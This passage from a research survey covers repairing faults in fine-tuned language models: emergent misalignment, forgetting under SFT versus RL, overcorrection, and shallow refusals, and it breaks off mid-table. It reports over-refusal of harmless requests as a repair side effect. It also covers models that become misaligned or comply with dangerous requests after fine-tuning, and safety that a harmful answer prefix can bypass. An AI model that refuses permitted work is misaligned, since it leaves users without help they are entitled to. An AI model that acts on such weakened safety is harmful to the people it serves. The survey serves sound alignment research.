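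Dubiński and colleagues found that such framing can restrict bad behaviour to certain contexts without removing it. GPT-4.1, trained on insecure code presented as educational, gave 7.1% misaligned answers when the test question also mentioned a class. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect. Models trained with the "evil assistant" instruction also misbehaved when given harmless instructions, such as to be direct and honest. The intention account is compatible with the idea of a character, since an implied motive may determine which character the model adopts, and when.

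A third account concerns the training process. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that training reaches a generally misaligned model more easily than one that misbehaves only in the chosen field. In their own experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that broad misalignment usually grew as the loss on the narrow task fell. They tried several learning schedules to see if a model could learn the task equally well without the broad misalignment, but none was clearly better.

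*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports more encouraging results. In most cases, stopping training early avoided emergent misalignment altogether and kept over 90% of the improvement on the task. The exception was reckless medical advice, where misalignment appeared early and could not be separated from learning the task. This makes sense if the effect depends on how close the task is to the broader fault, because bad medical advice is already harmful to the user, whereas insecure code looks more like a technical matter.

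*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow training wears away a model's earlier safety training. That may contribute, but it cannot be the whole cause, because Wang and colleagues ran the same SFT on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. If fine-tuning only exposed the pretrained model, the misaligned model should also do badly on the same questions as the pretrained one. Zhang and colleagues found that the two models' results were only weakly related, with average correlations of about 0.3.

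Their most useful result for repairs came from comparing a model's internal activity on training and test prompts before fine-tuning. The more the two overlapped, the more similarly fine-tuning changed the model's activity on them. Similarly, English detoxification worked best in languages that mGPT represented much as it did English. In both cases, the effects of training spread furthest to inputs that the model already processed much like the training data. Overlap is only a partial explanation, since it does not account for why a change in the user's stated reason can make the same code harmless.

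Pretraining data may also affect the spread. In an artificial setting, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied how much of a "misaligned" way of doing tasks appeared in the pretraining data. More exposure made the effects of later bad training spread more broadly when the task was hard, but made little difference when it was easy.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, note that nobody has tested these explanations against each other, because each rests on different models, data and training settings. Most studies also measure misalignment with a few dozen questions at most, and the result can change with the choice of questions, the judge or the cut-off score. They therefore built a benchmark of 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, and applied it to eight models and 13 harmful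 datasets. They left out test items from the same field as the training data and checked whether a model had merely become less capable. Models with nearly the same score on the usual eight questions differed greatly in which behaviours had worsened. So even if a repair brings that single score back to normal, a developer still has to check each behaviour separately.

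## What a fix can damage

Fixing a flaw can make a model worse at unrelated things. The model may lose old abilities or safety training. The fix may also go too far, so that a model trained to refuse dangerous requests starts refusing harmless ones too.

### Why models forget

Fixing one behaviour can damage others because the same weights produce them, and the loss is computed only on the repair data. If every example concerns relationship advice, the loss does not rise when an update also makes the model worse at arithmetic.

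Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analysed a simple model that shows an old behaviour a fraction *w* of the time and a new one otherwise. If the two never overlap and the training data contain only the new behaviour, the SFT loss includes the term −log(1 − *w*). This term falls from 0.69 when *w* is a half to 0.11 when it is a tenth, and reaches 0 only when the model never shows the old behaviour, even if it could do so perfectly. If a tenth of the training examples show the old behaviour, the ideal *w* is also a tenth. In a real chatbot, the prompt helps determine which behaviour is appropriate, so relationship advice and arithmetic do not compete this directly, but they still share weights.

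Even flawless examples can cause forgetting. "4" and "four" are both correct answers to 2 + 2, but a teacher may always write "four". Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, studied a simple classifier with several equivalent wordings for each answer. SFT teaches the classifier the teacher's preferred wordings along with the right answers. The same weights score the wordings on every task, so a preferred wording can score highest on an earlier task's prompts even where its meaning is wrong. RL rewards all correct wordings equally and does not teach a preference among them. The researchers proved that, under certain conditions, SFT on a new task causes the classifier to make errors on an earlier task it had mastered, while RL causes none. The classifier is too simple to show how much forgetting in language models has this cause, but the result is another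 reason to write corrections in the model's own style.

### Supervised fine-tuning compared with RL

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of copies of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, some with SFT and others with RL, under different settings. They then tested the copies on six unrelated benchmarks, including common sense, general knowledge and programming. With RL, scores on these benchmarks barely changed as the model improved at its new task. With SFT, the scores fell as the model improved, most steeply when the new task was mathematics. The researchers found the same pattern in a robot-control model that learned to pick up a can and was tested on opening and closing drawers.

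They found that the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on prompts from the new task, predicted forgetting best. To study this with less compute, they trained a small image network to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even digit as a correct label for an even image. The network had also learned to recognise clothing, so they could measure how much of that ability it lost. In this network, KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and the total change in the weights explained 34%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

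Because many labels were correct, the researchers also calculated which of them would change the network least. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. RL's advantage therefore seems to come from training on answers the model already gives fairly often, rather than from RL itself.

A comparison of four methods on the chemistry questions supports this. Ordinary RL and a version that only reinforced correct answers, without penalising wrong ones, caused little forgetting. SFT and SimPO, a preference method without a reference model, caused much more. DPO may have the same problem, since it also usually trains on fixed pairs. But the researchers took SimPO's rejected answers from another model, so DPO with a reference model and pairs from the model being repaired might do better.

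In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), Chen, Razin and colleagues found the same difference in larger models. They ran SFT on correct answers from a Llama model with 70 billion weights. The table shows, in percentage points, the gain on the task they trained on and the average loss on other tasks, including mathematics and safety tests. A negative loss is a slight improvement.

| Model and task trained | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | RL gain | RL loss elsewhere |
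|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

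Smaller training steps reduced the forgetting from SFT, but the model then learned less, even with more passes through the data.

SFT can cause much less forgetting than this if the model generates new training answers before each pass through the data. When Chen, Razin and colleagues trained a model this way, it learned as much as with ordinary SFT or more, with little or no forgetting. When they sampled answers only once, before training, and ran SFT on the correct ones, forgetting was still severe. Developers who take repair examples from the model itself may therefore also need to refresh them during training. The consistency training described earlier did preserve accuracy with the model's own answers, perhaps because it only extended answers the model already gave and taught no new skill.

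### Where RL also forgets

Two papers confirm that SFT causes more forgetting than RL. In *GFT* (2026), SFT in one field lowered scores on arithmetic word problems and science questions, while RL largely preserved them. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model learned to answer science questions faster with SFT than with RL, but forgot more.

RL offers less protection against forgetting when a model learns several tasks in a row. Luo, Wang and colleagues argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) that earlier studies used old datasets that models may have seen in pretraining, or tasks that were too similar. They trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen model that handles images on five recent datasets, ranging from medical questions to financial charts. With SFT, average accuracy fell from 62.8% just after the model learned each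 task to 40.3% at the end of the sequence. With GRPO, a common RL algorithm, it fell from 59.3% to 48.5%. The model forgot less with GRPO, but a company that repairs one fault after another could lose considerable accuracy on earlier tasks with either method.

During RL, a model can forget how to solve some questions even when the training dataset stays fixed. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, tracked how often a model solved each test question during training. For an 8-billion-weight Qwen model trained on mathematics, the success rate on a question peaked on average 28.2 points above its starting rate, but the model had lost 17.5 of those points by the end. The standard algorithm learns from a question only if some sampled answers are right and others wrong. A question that the model always gets right therefore stops contributing to training,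 and the model can forget how to solve it. If every sampled answer then becomes wrong, the algorithm can't learn from the question either.

The link between KL divergence and forgetting has also proved less general than Shenfeld and colleagues suggested. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate link on one dataset and often the reverse on another, although each comparison had only six data points. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that greater divergence accompanied more forgetting with evolution strategies, which train a model using random changes to its weights, but not with RL. A large divergence is a reason to test a repaired model more carefully, but the model may be damaged even if the divergence is small.

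### Small corrections and full fine-tuning

LoRA restricts a repair to a small correction, which may limit the damage. Biderman, Portes and colleagues compared it with full fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024). They trained the model on questions and answers about either programming (about 73 million tokens) or mathematics (about 103 million), and measured forgetting by the average score on three tests of common sense and school science.

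In programming, the model forgot much less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. Its average on those tests fell to 50.9% with a LoRA correction of rank 64 (the number *r* that sets the correction's size) and to 41.4% with full fine-tuning. But the model also learned less with the smaller corrections. It solved 35.8% of programming problems at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64, compared with a peak of 49.7% with full fine-tuning. With a correction of rank 256, it matched that peak and still forgot less.

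LoRA showed little such benefit in mathematics. At rank 256, its best score was 63.4% of problems solved, compared with 64.2% for full fine-tuning. After 16 passes through the data, they scored nearly the same on the forgetting tests, at 56.7% and 55.9%. Biderman and colleagues concluded that LoRA can offer a better balance for programming and full fine-tuning for mathematics. Forgetting tended to increase with longer training, so a repair with a few thousand examples should do less harm than these runs.

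Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both had learned the new task equally well, but that it could forget more when the training steps were too large. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also found a substantial loss of old abilities with ordinary LoRA. Penalising changes likely to harm them recovered roughly four percentage points.

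### When a repair goes too far

Forgetting lowers a model's score on old tests, but overcorrection can produce a high score. For example, a model that refuses everything scores perfectly on a test made up only of dangerous requests. To detect overcorrection, a developer also needs to test harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill weeds.

Even a small increase in the rate of wrong refusals matters because most requests are harmless. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and a repair makes the model refuse a further 20% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 requests, the model will correctly refuse 20 more requests and wrongly refuse 999 more.

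In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) measured both kinds of error in publicly available fine-tuned models. Their 15 benchmarks cover harmful requests, help with cyberattacks, refusal of harmless requests, and general knowledge and reasoning. A programming model fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-1B scored 3.1 points worse on safety than the original assistant but 12.6 points better on accepting harmless requests. A single safety score would not have shown how this model differed from the study's Qwen models, whose average safety score did not fall and whose decline came mostly from refusing harmless requests too often.

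Excessive hedging, such as InstructGPT's evasive answer about the cannonball and the pumpkin, needs a different test. A developer can ask some questions with well-established answers and others where doubt is justified, and count how often the model gives no definite answer to each kind. After fixing sycophancy, the developer should also check that the model still accepts correct evidence, as Ma and colleagues did.

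Coldness is harder to score because it is partly a matter of taste. Some users found GPT-5 cold, but too much else had changed since GPT-4o to attribute this to the work against sycophancy. A better test would give the model the same everyday messages before and after the fix, then ask people to rate the answers without knowing which is which. They would rate accuracy separately, since people may prefer an answer because it flatters them.

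### When ordinary fine-tuning weakens safety

A business that fine-tunes a chatbot for its own work may accidentally make it less safe. Unlike emergent misalignment, this can happen even when the training examples contain nothing harmful. In a dataset of summaries or database queries, the assistant always does what the user asks, so nothing in the data preserves the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

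In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several safety-trained models on three harmless tasks. The table shows the percentage of dangerous requests that three of the models complied with. The last column gives the range across the three tasks after a repair with a single example.

| Model | Before | After database queries | After school mathematics | After dialogue summaries | After repair |
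|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 18.5 | 7.6 | 30.9 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 34.5 | 29.4 | 45.2 | 16.4–18.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1 | 27.0 | 14.5 | 33.9 | 9.1–10.3 |

The repair example was a request for help getting around security checks, followed by a short refusal. The researchers ran SFT on it ten times. Performance on the customer's task fell by at most 0.3 points. In a separate test with Llama-2-7B, the repair took about a minute of processor time, while the only other method that fully restored safety took nearly two and a half hours. The repair also worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, though the researchers used ten examples there because OpenAI's service requires at least ten.

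"One example" somewhat understates the work, because an algorithm selected that example from 256 candidates. After the repair, Mistral and Qwen refused more than they had before any fine-tuning. That may be purely an improvement, but the comparison of repair methods measured only safety, the customer's task, general knowledge and chat quality. It didn't test whether the models refused harmless requests, so overcorrection remains possible.

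A retest found the method much less reliable on models fine-tuned on harmful material. *TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a Llama model and a newer Qwen model trained on mixtures of harmful examples and ordinary tasks. The method raised the share of safe responses to between 33% and 47% for Llama and between 7% and 40% for Qwen, whereas Zhang, He and colleagues had reported almost complete recovery from similar mixtures. The two groups used different test questions, and the retest comes from the developers of a rival method. The retest doesn't contradict the results for models fine-tuned on harmless data, where one example may still be enough.

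With the rival method, TRACE, the company prepares a safety patch in advance. It simulates the gradual loss of safety in its own copy of the model and trains a LoRA patch to restore refusals at every stage while preserving performance on ordinary tasks. It then adds the same patch to every customer's version. On the mixtures, the patched models gave safe responses at least 94% of the time, and their performance on the customers' tasks stayed within 1.7 points of the unpatched models' performance. Applying the patch takes about half a second per customer, compared with about ten seconds for the one-example repair, but the company first has to train a patch for each base model (here, the safety-trained assistant that customers start from).

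Han and Takahashi built a patch that needs no training. They calculate a small correction from the original assistant's internal activity and add it to models derived from that assistant. Eight models related to Llama-3.2-1B, some deliberately unsafe, averaged 4.9 points below the original assistant on safety and 9.5 points below it on general ability. The patch restored refusals, raising safety by about 8.5 points, but barely changed general ability. On the Qwen models, gains in safety came more clearly with worse handling of harmless requests or lower general ability.

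### Protecting what already works

The most direct protection against forgetting is replay, which means mixing old examples into the new training data. Shen and colleagues replayed correct answers from earlier in the same RL run and reduced forgetting in seven of eight settings. For the 8-billion-weight Qwen model, forgetting fell from 17.5 points to 4.5, and final accuracy rose from 34.4% to 41.3%. Replay also reduced forgetting in all six of their SFT experiments, though final accuracy fell in three. Shuffling the SFT examples, instead of keeping them in the order RL had produced them, also helped in all six and requires no extra training.

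These experiments replayed answers to the task being trained, so they are only indirect evidence that replay protects unrelated abilities. When the original data are unavailable or private, a developer can replay the old model's own answers instead, as Zhao and colleagues did when training against goblins. The developer first removes any answers that contain the flaw being fixed.

The KL penalty has a mixed record. Chen, Razin and colleagues found that removing it from RL usually made little difference to forgetting. Luo and colleagues found that the penalty slowed learning without reliably preserving earlier tasks. Their convincing explanation is that developers usually apply it to prompts from the new task, while forgetting happens on other prompts. This would also explain why a KL penalty worked well against goblins, since Zhao and colleagues applied it to prompts outside the setting they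 were training. DPO's reference model has the same limitation, because the loss compares the trained model with the reference only on the training pairs.

Luo and colleagues instead penalised changes to the weights that had moved most during earlier tasks. This needs no old data, and average accuracy fell only from 69.7% to 67.3% over the five tasks. Protecting randomly chosen weights had almost no benefit.

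Weight averaging produces a model between the original and the repaired one. If *W* is an original weight matrix and LoRA has added *BA*, averaging the two models equally gives *W* + ½*BA*. The developer can try different fractions without training again, but a smaller fraction may weaken the repair as well as the damage. Li, He and colleagues describe the same trade-off in safety patches with a similar adjustable strength: weak patches leave harmful behaviour in place, while strong ones damage performance on the customer's task. With Llama, two such methods that add a scaled patch to the weights restored safety almost completely on one harmful dataset but left at least 84% of responses unsafe on two others, so a fraction that works for one repair may fail for the next.

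Whatever protection the developer chooses, the repaired model needs regression tests, which repeat the tests already run on the old model. They should cover abilities unrelated to the repair, as well as safety, responses to harmless requests, and tone. Small differences in score are hard to interpret because they can arise by chance. If two models each have an 80% chance of answering any question correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, their scores on 1,000 questions will differ by more than 3.5 percentage points about one time in 20. Comparing the models question by question is more informative than comparing averages, because the average stays the same if a repair causes many new failures and an equal number of improvements.

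## What changes inside a repaired model

A model that passes every test after a repair may have lost the fault, or it may still contain it but show it less often. Its answers look the same either way, so researchers have compared the inner workings of models before and after training. The first such studies used small or older models and mostly found that training leaves the unwanted ability in place. Later work confirms much of this, but this does not mean the repairs are superficial.

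### Activations, directions and probes

A language model computes a long list of numbers at each position in the text and updates the list layer by layer. The numbers are called activations, and the whole list is the model's internal state. The state determines how active each neuron is, and the neuron adds its output vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the state in proportion to that activity. The state after the last layer determines the probabilities of the next token.

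A model's internal state at a given layer is a list of numbers. A list of 1,000 numbers can be treated as a point in a space with 1,000 dimensions, and a concept such as toxicity often corresponds roughly to a direction in that space. Researchers find the direction with a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each number in the state by a weight and adds up the results. A successful probe shows that the state contains information about the concept. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers have to change the state and see whether the output changes.

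### How DPO makes a model less toxic

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 Medium, a small model that was already old. They used about 560,000 online comments to build a probe that distinguished toxic from harmless text with 94% accuracy. They then looked for neurons with output vectors close to the probe's direction and found that many of these promoted swear words and insults. Subtracting one such vector from the model's final state lowered the average toxicity of its text from 0.453 to 0.305, on a scale from 0 to 1.

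DPO lowered the toxicity score further, to 0.208, but hardly changed the toxic neurons. Lee and colleagues compared the weights before and after training by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was above 0.99 throughout the network. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had together moved the state that reached the toxic neurons out of the region where those neurons become active. The researchers concluded that the model had kept its ability to write toxic text and learned to bypass it.

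In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to test this account on GPT-2 Medium and three newer models. In each original model, they set selected neurons to their average activity after DPO and changed nothing else. If DPO works mainly by reducing the activity of toxic neurons, patching those neurons should produce most of DPO's effect. The table shows the toxicity scores.

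| Model | Original | 256 most toxic neurons patched | All neurons that moved away from toxicity patched | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |

The toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium and about 3% in Llama. The rest came from small shifts across the whole network. Slightly more than half of all neurons moved away from toxicity and the others moved towards it, so the improvement was a net effect.

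Yang and colleagues sort the helpful neurons into four groups, according to whether a neuron's output vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activity is normally positive or negative. Together, the groups contain every neuron whose activity changed in the helpful direction, so patching all four predictably reproduces most of DPO's effect. In a stronger test, which did not use the activity measured after DPO, the researchers changed the activity of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, in whichever direction should reduce toxicity. This worked at least as well as DPO in all four models, with a small loss in language quality.

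Lee and colleagues' claims that DPO changes the weights very little and that the vectors promoting toxic text remain therefore still hold, but their claim that DPO works mainly by suppressing those particular neurons does not. The explanation of why English detoxification spread to other languages also needs qualifying, because turning down mGPT's 36 toxic neurons by hand showed that they matter, but not that DPO worked mainly through them.

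Yang and colleagues' account depends on treating toxicity as a single direction. When they used three directions for GPT-2 Medium, many neurons pointed towards toxicity on one and away from it on another, and the neurons no longer fit cleanly into the four groups.

### Thin wrappers over old abilities

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) studied ordinary fine-tuning, without preference pairs. In one experiment, a small model learned to count how often a given letter, nearly always *a*, appeared in artificial strings. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count *b*'s, using strings that always contained exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model could get every answer right by counting the *a*'s as before and adding one.

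After this training, the model was much worse at its original task of counting *a*'s. But when the researchers deleted between 5 and 15 neurons, it could count *a*'s again and became worse at counting *b*'s. They could also still read the number of *a*'s from the model's state with a probe. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition a wrapper, because it changes what the model does with an ability but leaves the ability intact. Wrappers may explain some of the forgetting described in the previous section. However, in some runs with larger training steps the probe did worse, so fine-tuning can also alter the ability itself.

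In their more realistic experiment, the researchers trained small language models to write simple children's stories with various features, including plot twists, then fine-tuned them in several ways to stop writing twists. They also trained a control model only on stories without twists. They then trained all the models to write twists and compared how quickly each one learned. Before this last round of training, two of the six repaired models wrote twists as rarely as the control did. The table shows the percentage of their stories with a twist.

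| Model | Before relearning | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First repaired model | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Second repaired model | 12 | 44 | 81 | 81 |
| Control, never trained on twists | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

The repaired models relearned faster than the control, which suggests that they had kept much of the ability. The published percentages are rough, because nearly all are multiples of one sixteenth and so each probably comes from very few stories. The training loss is firmer evidence. It fell within 30 to 300 steps in the repaired models and never got as low in the control.

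Jain and colleagues found changes concentrated in a few neurons, whereas DPO spread its changes over the whole network. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because DPO penalises the model for moving away from the reference model, which favours many tiny changes over a few large ones. That is plausible, but the two groups also used different models and tasks, and neither compared SFT and DPO on the same fault.

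### Safety in the first few words

A change can also be shallow, affecting only the beginning of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured this in Llama-2-7B-Chat and an early Gemma model. At each token in a fixed set of harmful answers to 330 requests, they calculated the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the safety-trained model and those of its base model. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so once a harmful answer was under way, the two models would continue it in much the same way.

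Starting an answer with a few words of refusal can prevent most harmful answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Starting the base model's answers with a short refusal of this kind cut the share of harmful answers from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the wording. The base model had learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing seldom go on to help.

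The training methods do little to teach a model more than to open with a refusal. SFT examples do not begin with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. In RL, a model that always opens with a refusal never reaches the later part of a harmful answer, so it receives no penalty for what it would have written there. DPO allows the same shortcut because its formula uses only the log-probability of the whole answer. Making the first token 22,000 times less likely lowers that log-probability by 10, the same as making each of 100 tokens about 10% less likely.

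Qi and colleagues propose training on the missing cases. They wrote 256 examples in which the answer begins harmfully and then switches to a refusal. In half of the training samples the refusal came at the start, and in the other half after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. The loss covered only the refusal, so the model did not learn to write the harmful part. To protect the model's other behaviour, they mixed in ordinary requests paired with its own earlier answers. After this training, the divergence from the base model was much higher at later tokens, and the model was far more likely to correct itself after a harmful start. Its win rate on a general chat test fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

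They also showed that changes to the opening tokens of a response explain much of the safety that models lose in ordinary fine-tuning. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise dialogues raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. With a strong penalty on changes to the first five tokens and a weak one on the rest, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good. The penalty reduced performance more on school mathematics, where accuracy was 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

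Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) report in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* that standard DPO still has this weakness in more recent models. They used versions of Llama 3, Qwen3 and Yi-1.5 with 8 or 9 billion weights and no built-in safeguards. They first had to clean the data because 82% of the answers marked as better in one popular safety dataset were unsafe. They then sorted the pairs from easy to hard and ran DPO in three stages, using the model trained in each stage as the reference model for the next. This suppressed harmful answers about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between the 20th and 100th tokens. The rate of harmful answers on unfamiliar tests was 13.6 percentage points lower, and the models still refused almost no harmless requests.

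Changing the reference model may be part of the reason, because it resets every margin to zero and restores a training signal that would otherwise have faded.

Partway through a harmful answer, a model with shallow refusals may have information in its internal state that the answer is harmful, but lack the habit of acting on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and probing the model's state at that point. Harmful and harmless answers were easy to tell apart there, and became easier to tell apart as the answer got longer. Probing the state at the model's own words gave a much weaker signal.

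### One direction or many

*D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) makes the boldest claim about how little DPO changes, concluding that it teaches a model how to behave but not what to believe. The researchers trained a Llama model with 7 billion weights on general preference data and recorded its final-layer state for the same prompts before and after training. The shift was nearly the same for every prompt, with cosine similarities to the average shift in the high 0.9s. Subtracting the average shift from the trained model's state restored almost all of its old behaviour.

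The conclusion goes well beyond the measurements. The experiments cover one family of older models, and the comparison of shifts uses only the final layer, where the state is closest to a choice of words. The mathematical argument is also weaker than it looks. For a single token, DPO pushes the state along the difference between the vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens, as in Razin and colleagues' explanation of likelihood displacement. But *MetaSteer* (2026) points out that the formula does not imply one direction for all examples, because these tokens vary from pair to pair. For longer answers, the formula is exact only where the two answers first differ.

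In *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025), a single fixed vector captured part of what preference training teaches. Adding the best such vector to the internal state of a small Gemma model lowered its preference loss from 6.99 to 5.39. The paper concludes that a fixed vector cannot represent preferences that depend on context.

A uniform shift from DPO may be enough to make a model's tone warmer, but fixing sycophancy requires more, because the right response depends on whether the user has offered good evidence. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama only on examples of resisting pressure, it also became less willing to accept correct evidence. A uniform push towards standing firm would have this effect, but they did not examine the model's activations, so this is only a possible explanation.

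Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that post-training barely changed where models stored facts. They compared base models with their post-trained versions, mainly in the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families. To locate a fact, they gave a model a true statement, such as that Paris is in France, and a false one, such as that Seattle is in France. They copied the internal state from the true statement into the model's processing of the false one, one position and layer at a time, and noted where this made the model answer "true". The locations were almost identical before and after post-training, with correlations of at least 0.98 for Llama. The same held for models that had only had SFT.

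The direction that separates true statements from false ones also stayed much the same, but the direction for refusal changed. Internal states copied from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained model, while the reverse often failed. Du and colleagues infer that post-training keeps the old representations of knowledge and adds new ones, which a thin wrapper would not explain.

### Repairing a small circuit

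Lee and colleagues asked whether training could remove the unwanted parts of a network instead of bypassing them. In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) came close to trying this with wrong answers to mathematics problems. They looked for a circuit (a small set of components that together produce a behaviour) whose removal would make the model answer correctly.

In one study, researchers collected problems that Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B got wrong and had another model correct the answers with as few changes as possible. They froze the weights and gave each row of the network's neuron layers a switch that could turn it off. They trained the switches to make the corrected answers more likely without disturbing answers that were already right. They then sampled new answers from the model with some rows off and used reinforcement learning to improve the choice of rows. Finally, they turned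 back on every row that did not need to be off and fine-tuned only the rows that were still off, about 1.5% of the total.

Switching these rows off raised Llama's accuracy on the collected problems from 6% to 69%. Fine-tuning them raised it to 75.5%. The table compares this repair with an ordinary LoRA repair on GSM8K, a general test of school mathematics. The last two columns give the average score on eight other tests.

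| Model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after LoRA | GSM8K after circuit repair | Other tests before | Other tests after circuit repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80% | 88% | 91% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 50% | 77% | 62.4% | 61.2% |

LoRA's poor result on Llama suggests that its settings did not suit that model. The comparison on Qwen is therefore fairer, and the advantage there is only three points.

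Whether the rows contain the cause of the errors is less certain. When Liu and colleagues ran the same optimisation from random sets of rows of the same size, it fixed at most 13.5% of the problems on average, compared with 90% to 95% for the located rows. But choosing which rows to switch off is a form of training, and it may overfit to the particular problems. Liu and colleagues also located circuits for five specific kinds of error in each model, then reworded the problems and switched off the same rows. The average gain fell from 87 points to 15 for Qwen and from 75 to 46 for Llama. Some of the reworded problems were easier to begin with, which left less room for improvement, but Qwen still got most of the reworded problems wrong after the repair.

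A medical test supports the same conclusion. The repair raised Llama's accuracy on a collection of failed questions from 0% to 81%, but its accuracy on the full medical benchmark stayed at 59%. The fix was narrow, no matter how precisely the method located the rows. The method does look promising for repairing faults in sequence, because after five repairs, no earlier repair had lost more than 8 points.

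### When suppression is enough

These studies give good evidence that old mechanisms usually survive a repair, but it is often wrong to conclude from this that the repair is shallow. Small changes to the weights are also weak evidence of a shallow repair, since they are normal even when a model learns something useful. For example, Morris and colleagues considerably improved a model's mathematics by training just 13 numbers.

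A repair should also preserve some of the old knowledge. A model that could no longer represent toxic language would be useless for moderating a forum or translating a quarrel in a novel. ChatGPT should still be able to write a fairy tale about goblins when a user asks for one. If a probe for toxicity still works after a repair, that may only mean the model can recognise what it has learned to avoid.

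A suppressed fault may never return in normal use. If it does return, further training is often the most likely cause. For example, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on harmless dialogue summaries made it comply with dangerous requests far more often. A single safety example was enough to restore its refusals, so the mechanisms behind them had probably survived the fine-tuning, just as the mechanisms behind a fault can survive a repair.

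To claim that a repair has removed a fault, a developer would need to compare the repaired model with a control model that never had it, as Jain and colleagues did with plot twists. The repaired model should relearn the fault no faster than the control, and a probe should find no more trace of the fault in it than in the control. Deleting any small group of neurons should not bring the fault back. Passing only one of these tests is weak evidence. For example, a linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

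A control model that never had the fault is very expensive to make when the fault comes from pretraining, because someone has to pretrain another model on filtered text. If the fault arose in post-training, the developer may already have a suitable control saved from before the mistake. OpenAI, for instance, could train its repaired model and a copy from before the "Nerdy" reward on the same few answers about goblins, and see which picks up the habit sooner. If the repaired model learns it much faster, the habit was only suppressed, and the company should test for it again after each new round of training.

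## Missing knowledge and missing ability

Suppressing a bad answer helps only if the model can produce a better one. When a fact or skill is missing, developers can try to add it through training, train the model to disclose the gap, or let the model look up the answer.

### Training on new facts

The obvious way to add a fact is SFT on examples that state it. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested what this does to PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google. To find out which facts the model had already learned, they first asked it questions built from the public database Wikidata, such as who founded an organisation or where a place is. They put each question in ten different prompts, each with four worked examples of the same kind of question. For each prompt, they recorded one answer generated by always choosing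 the most probable token and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to sort the questions into four categories.

They then trained copies of the model on equally sized datasets, each from a single category, and tested them on different questions. The second-to-last column of the table gives the accuracy on those questions when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data. The last column gives the accuracy after 50 passes.

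| Category | Answers before training | Share of questions | Accuracy at the peak | Accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
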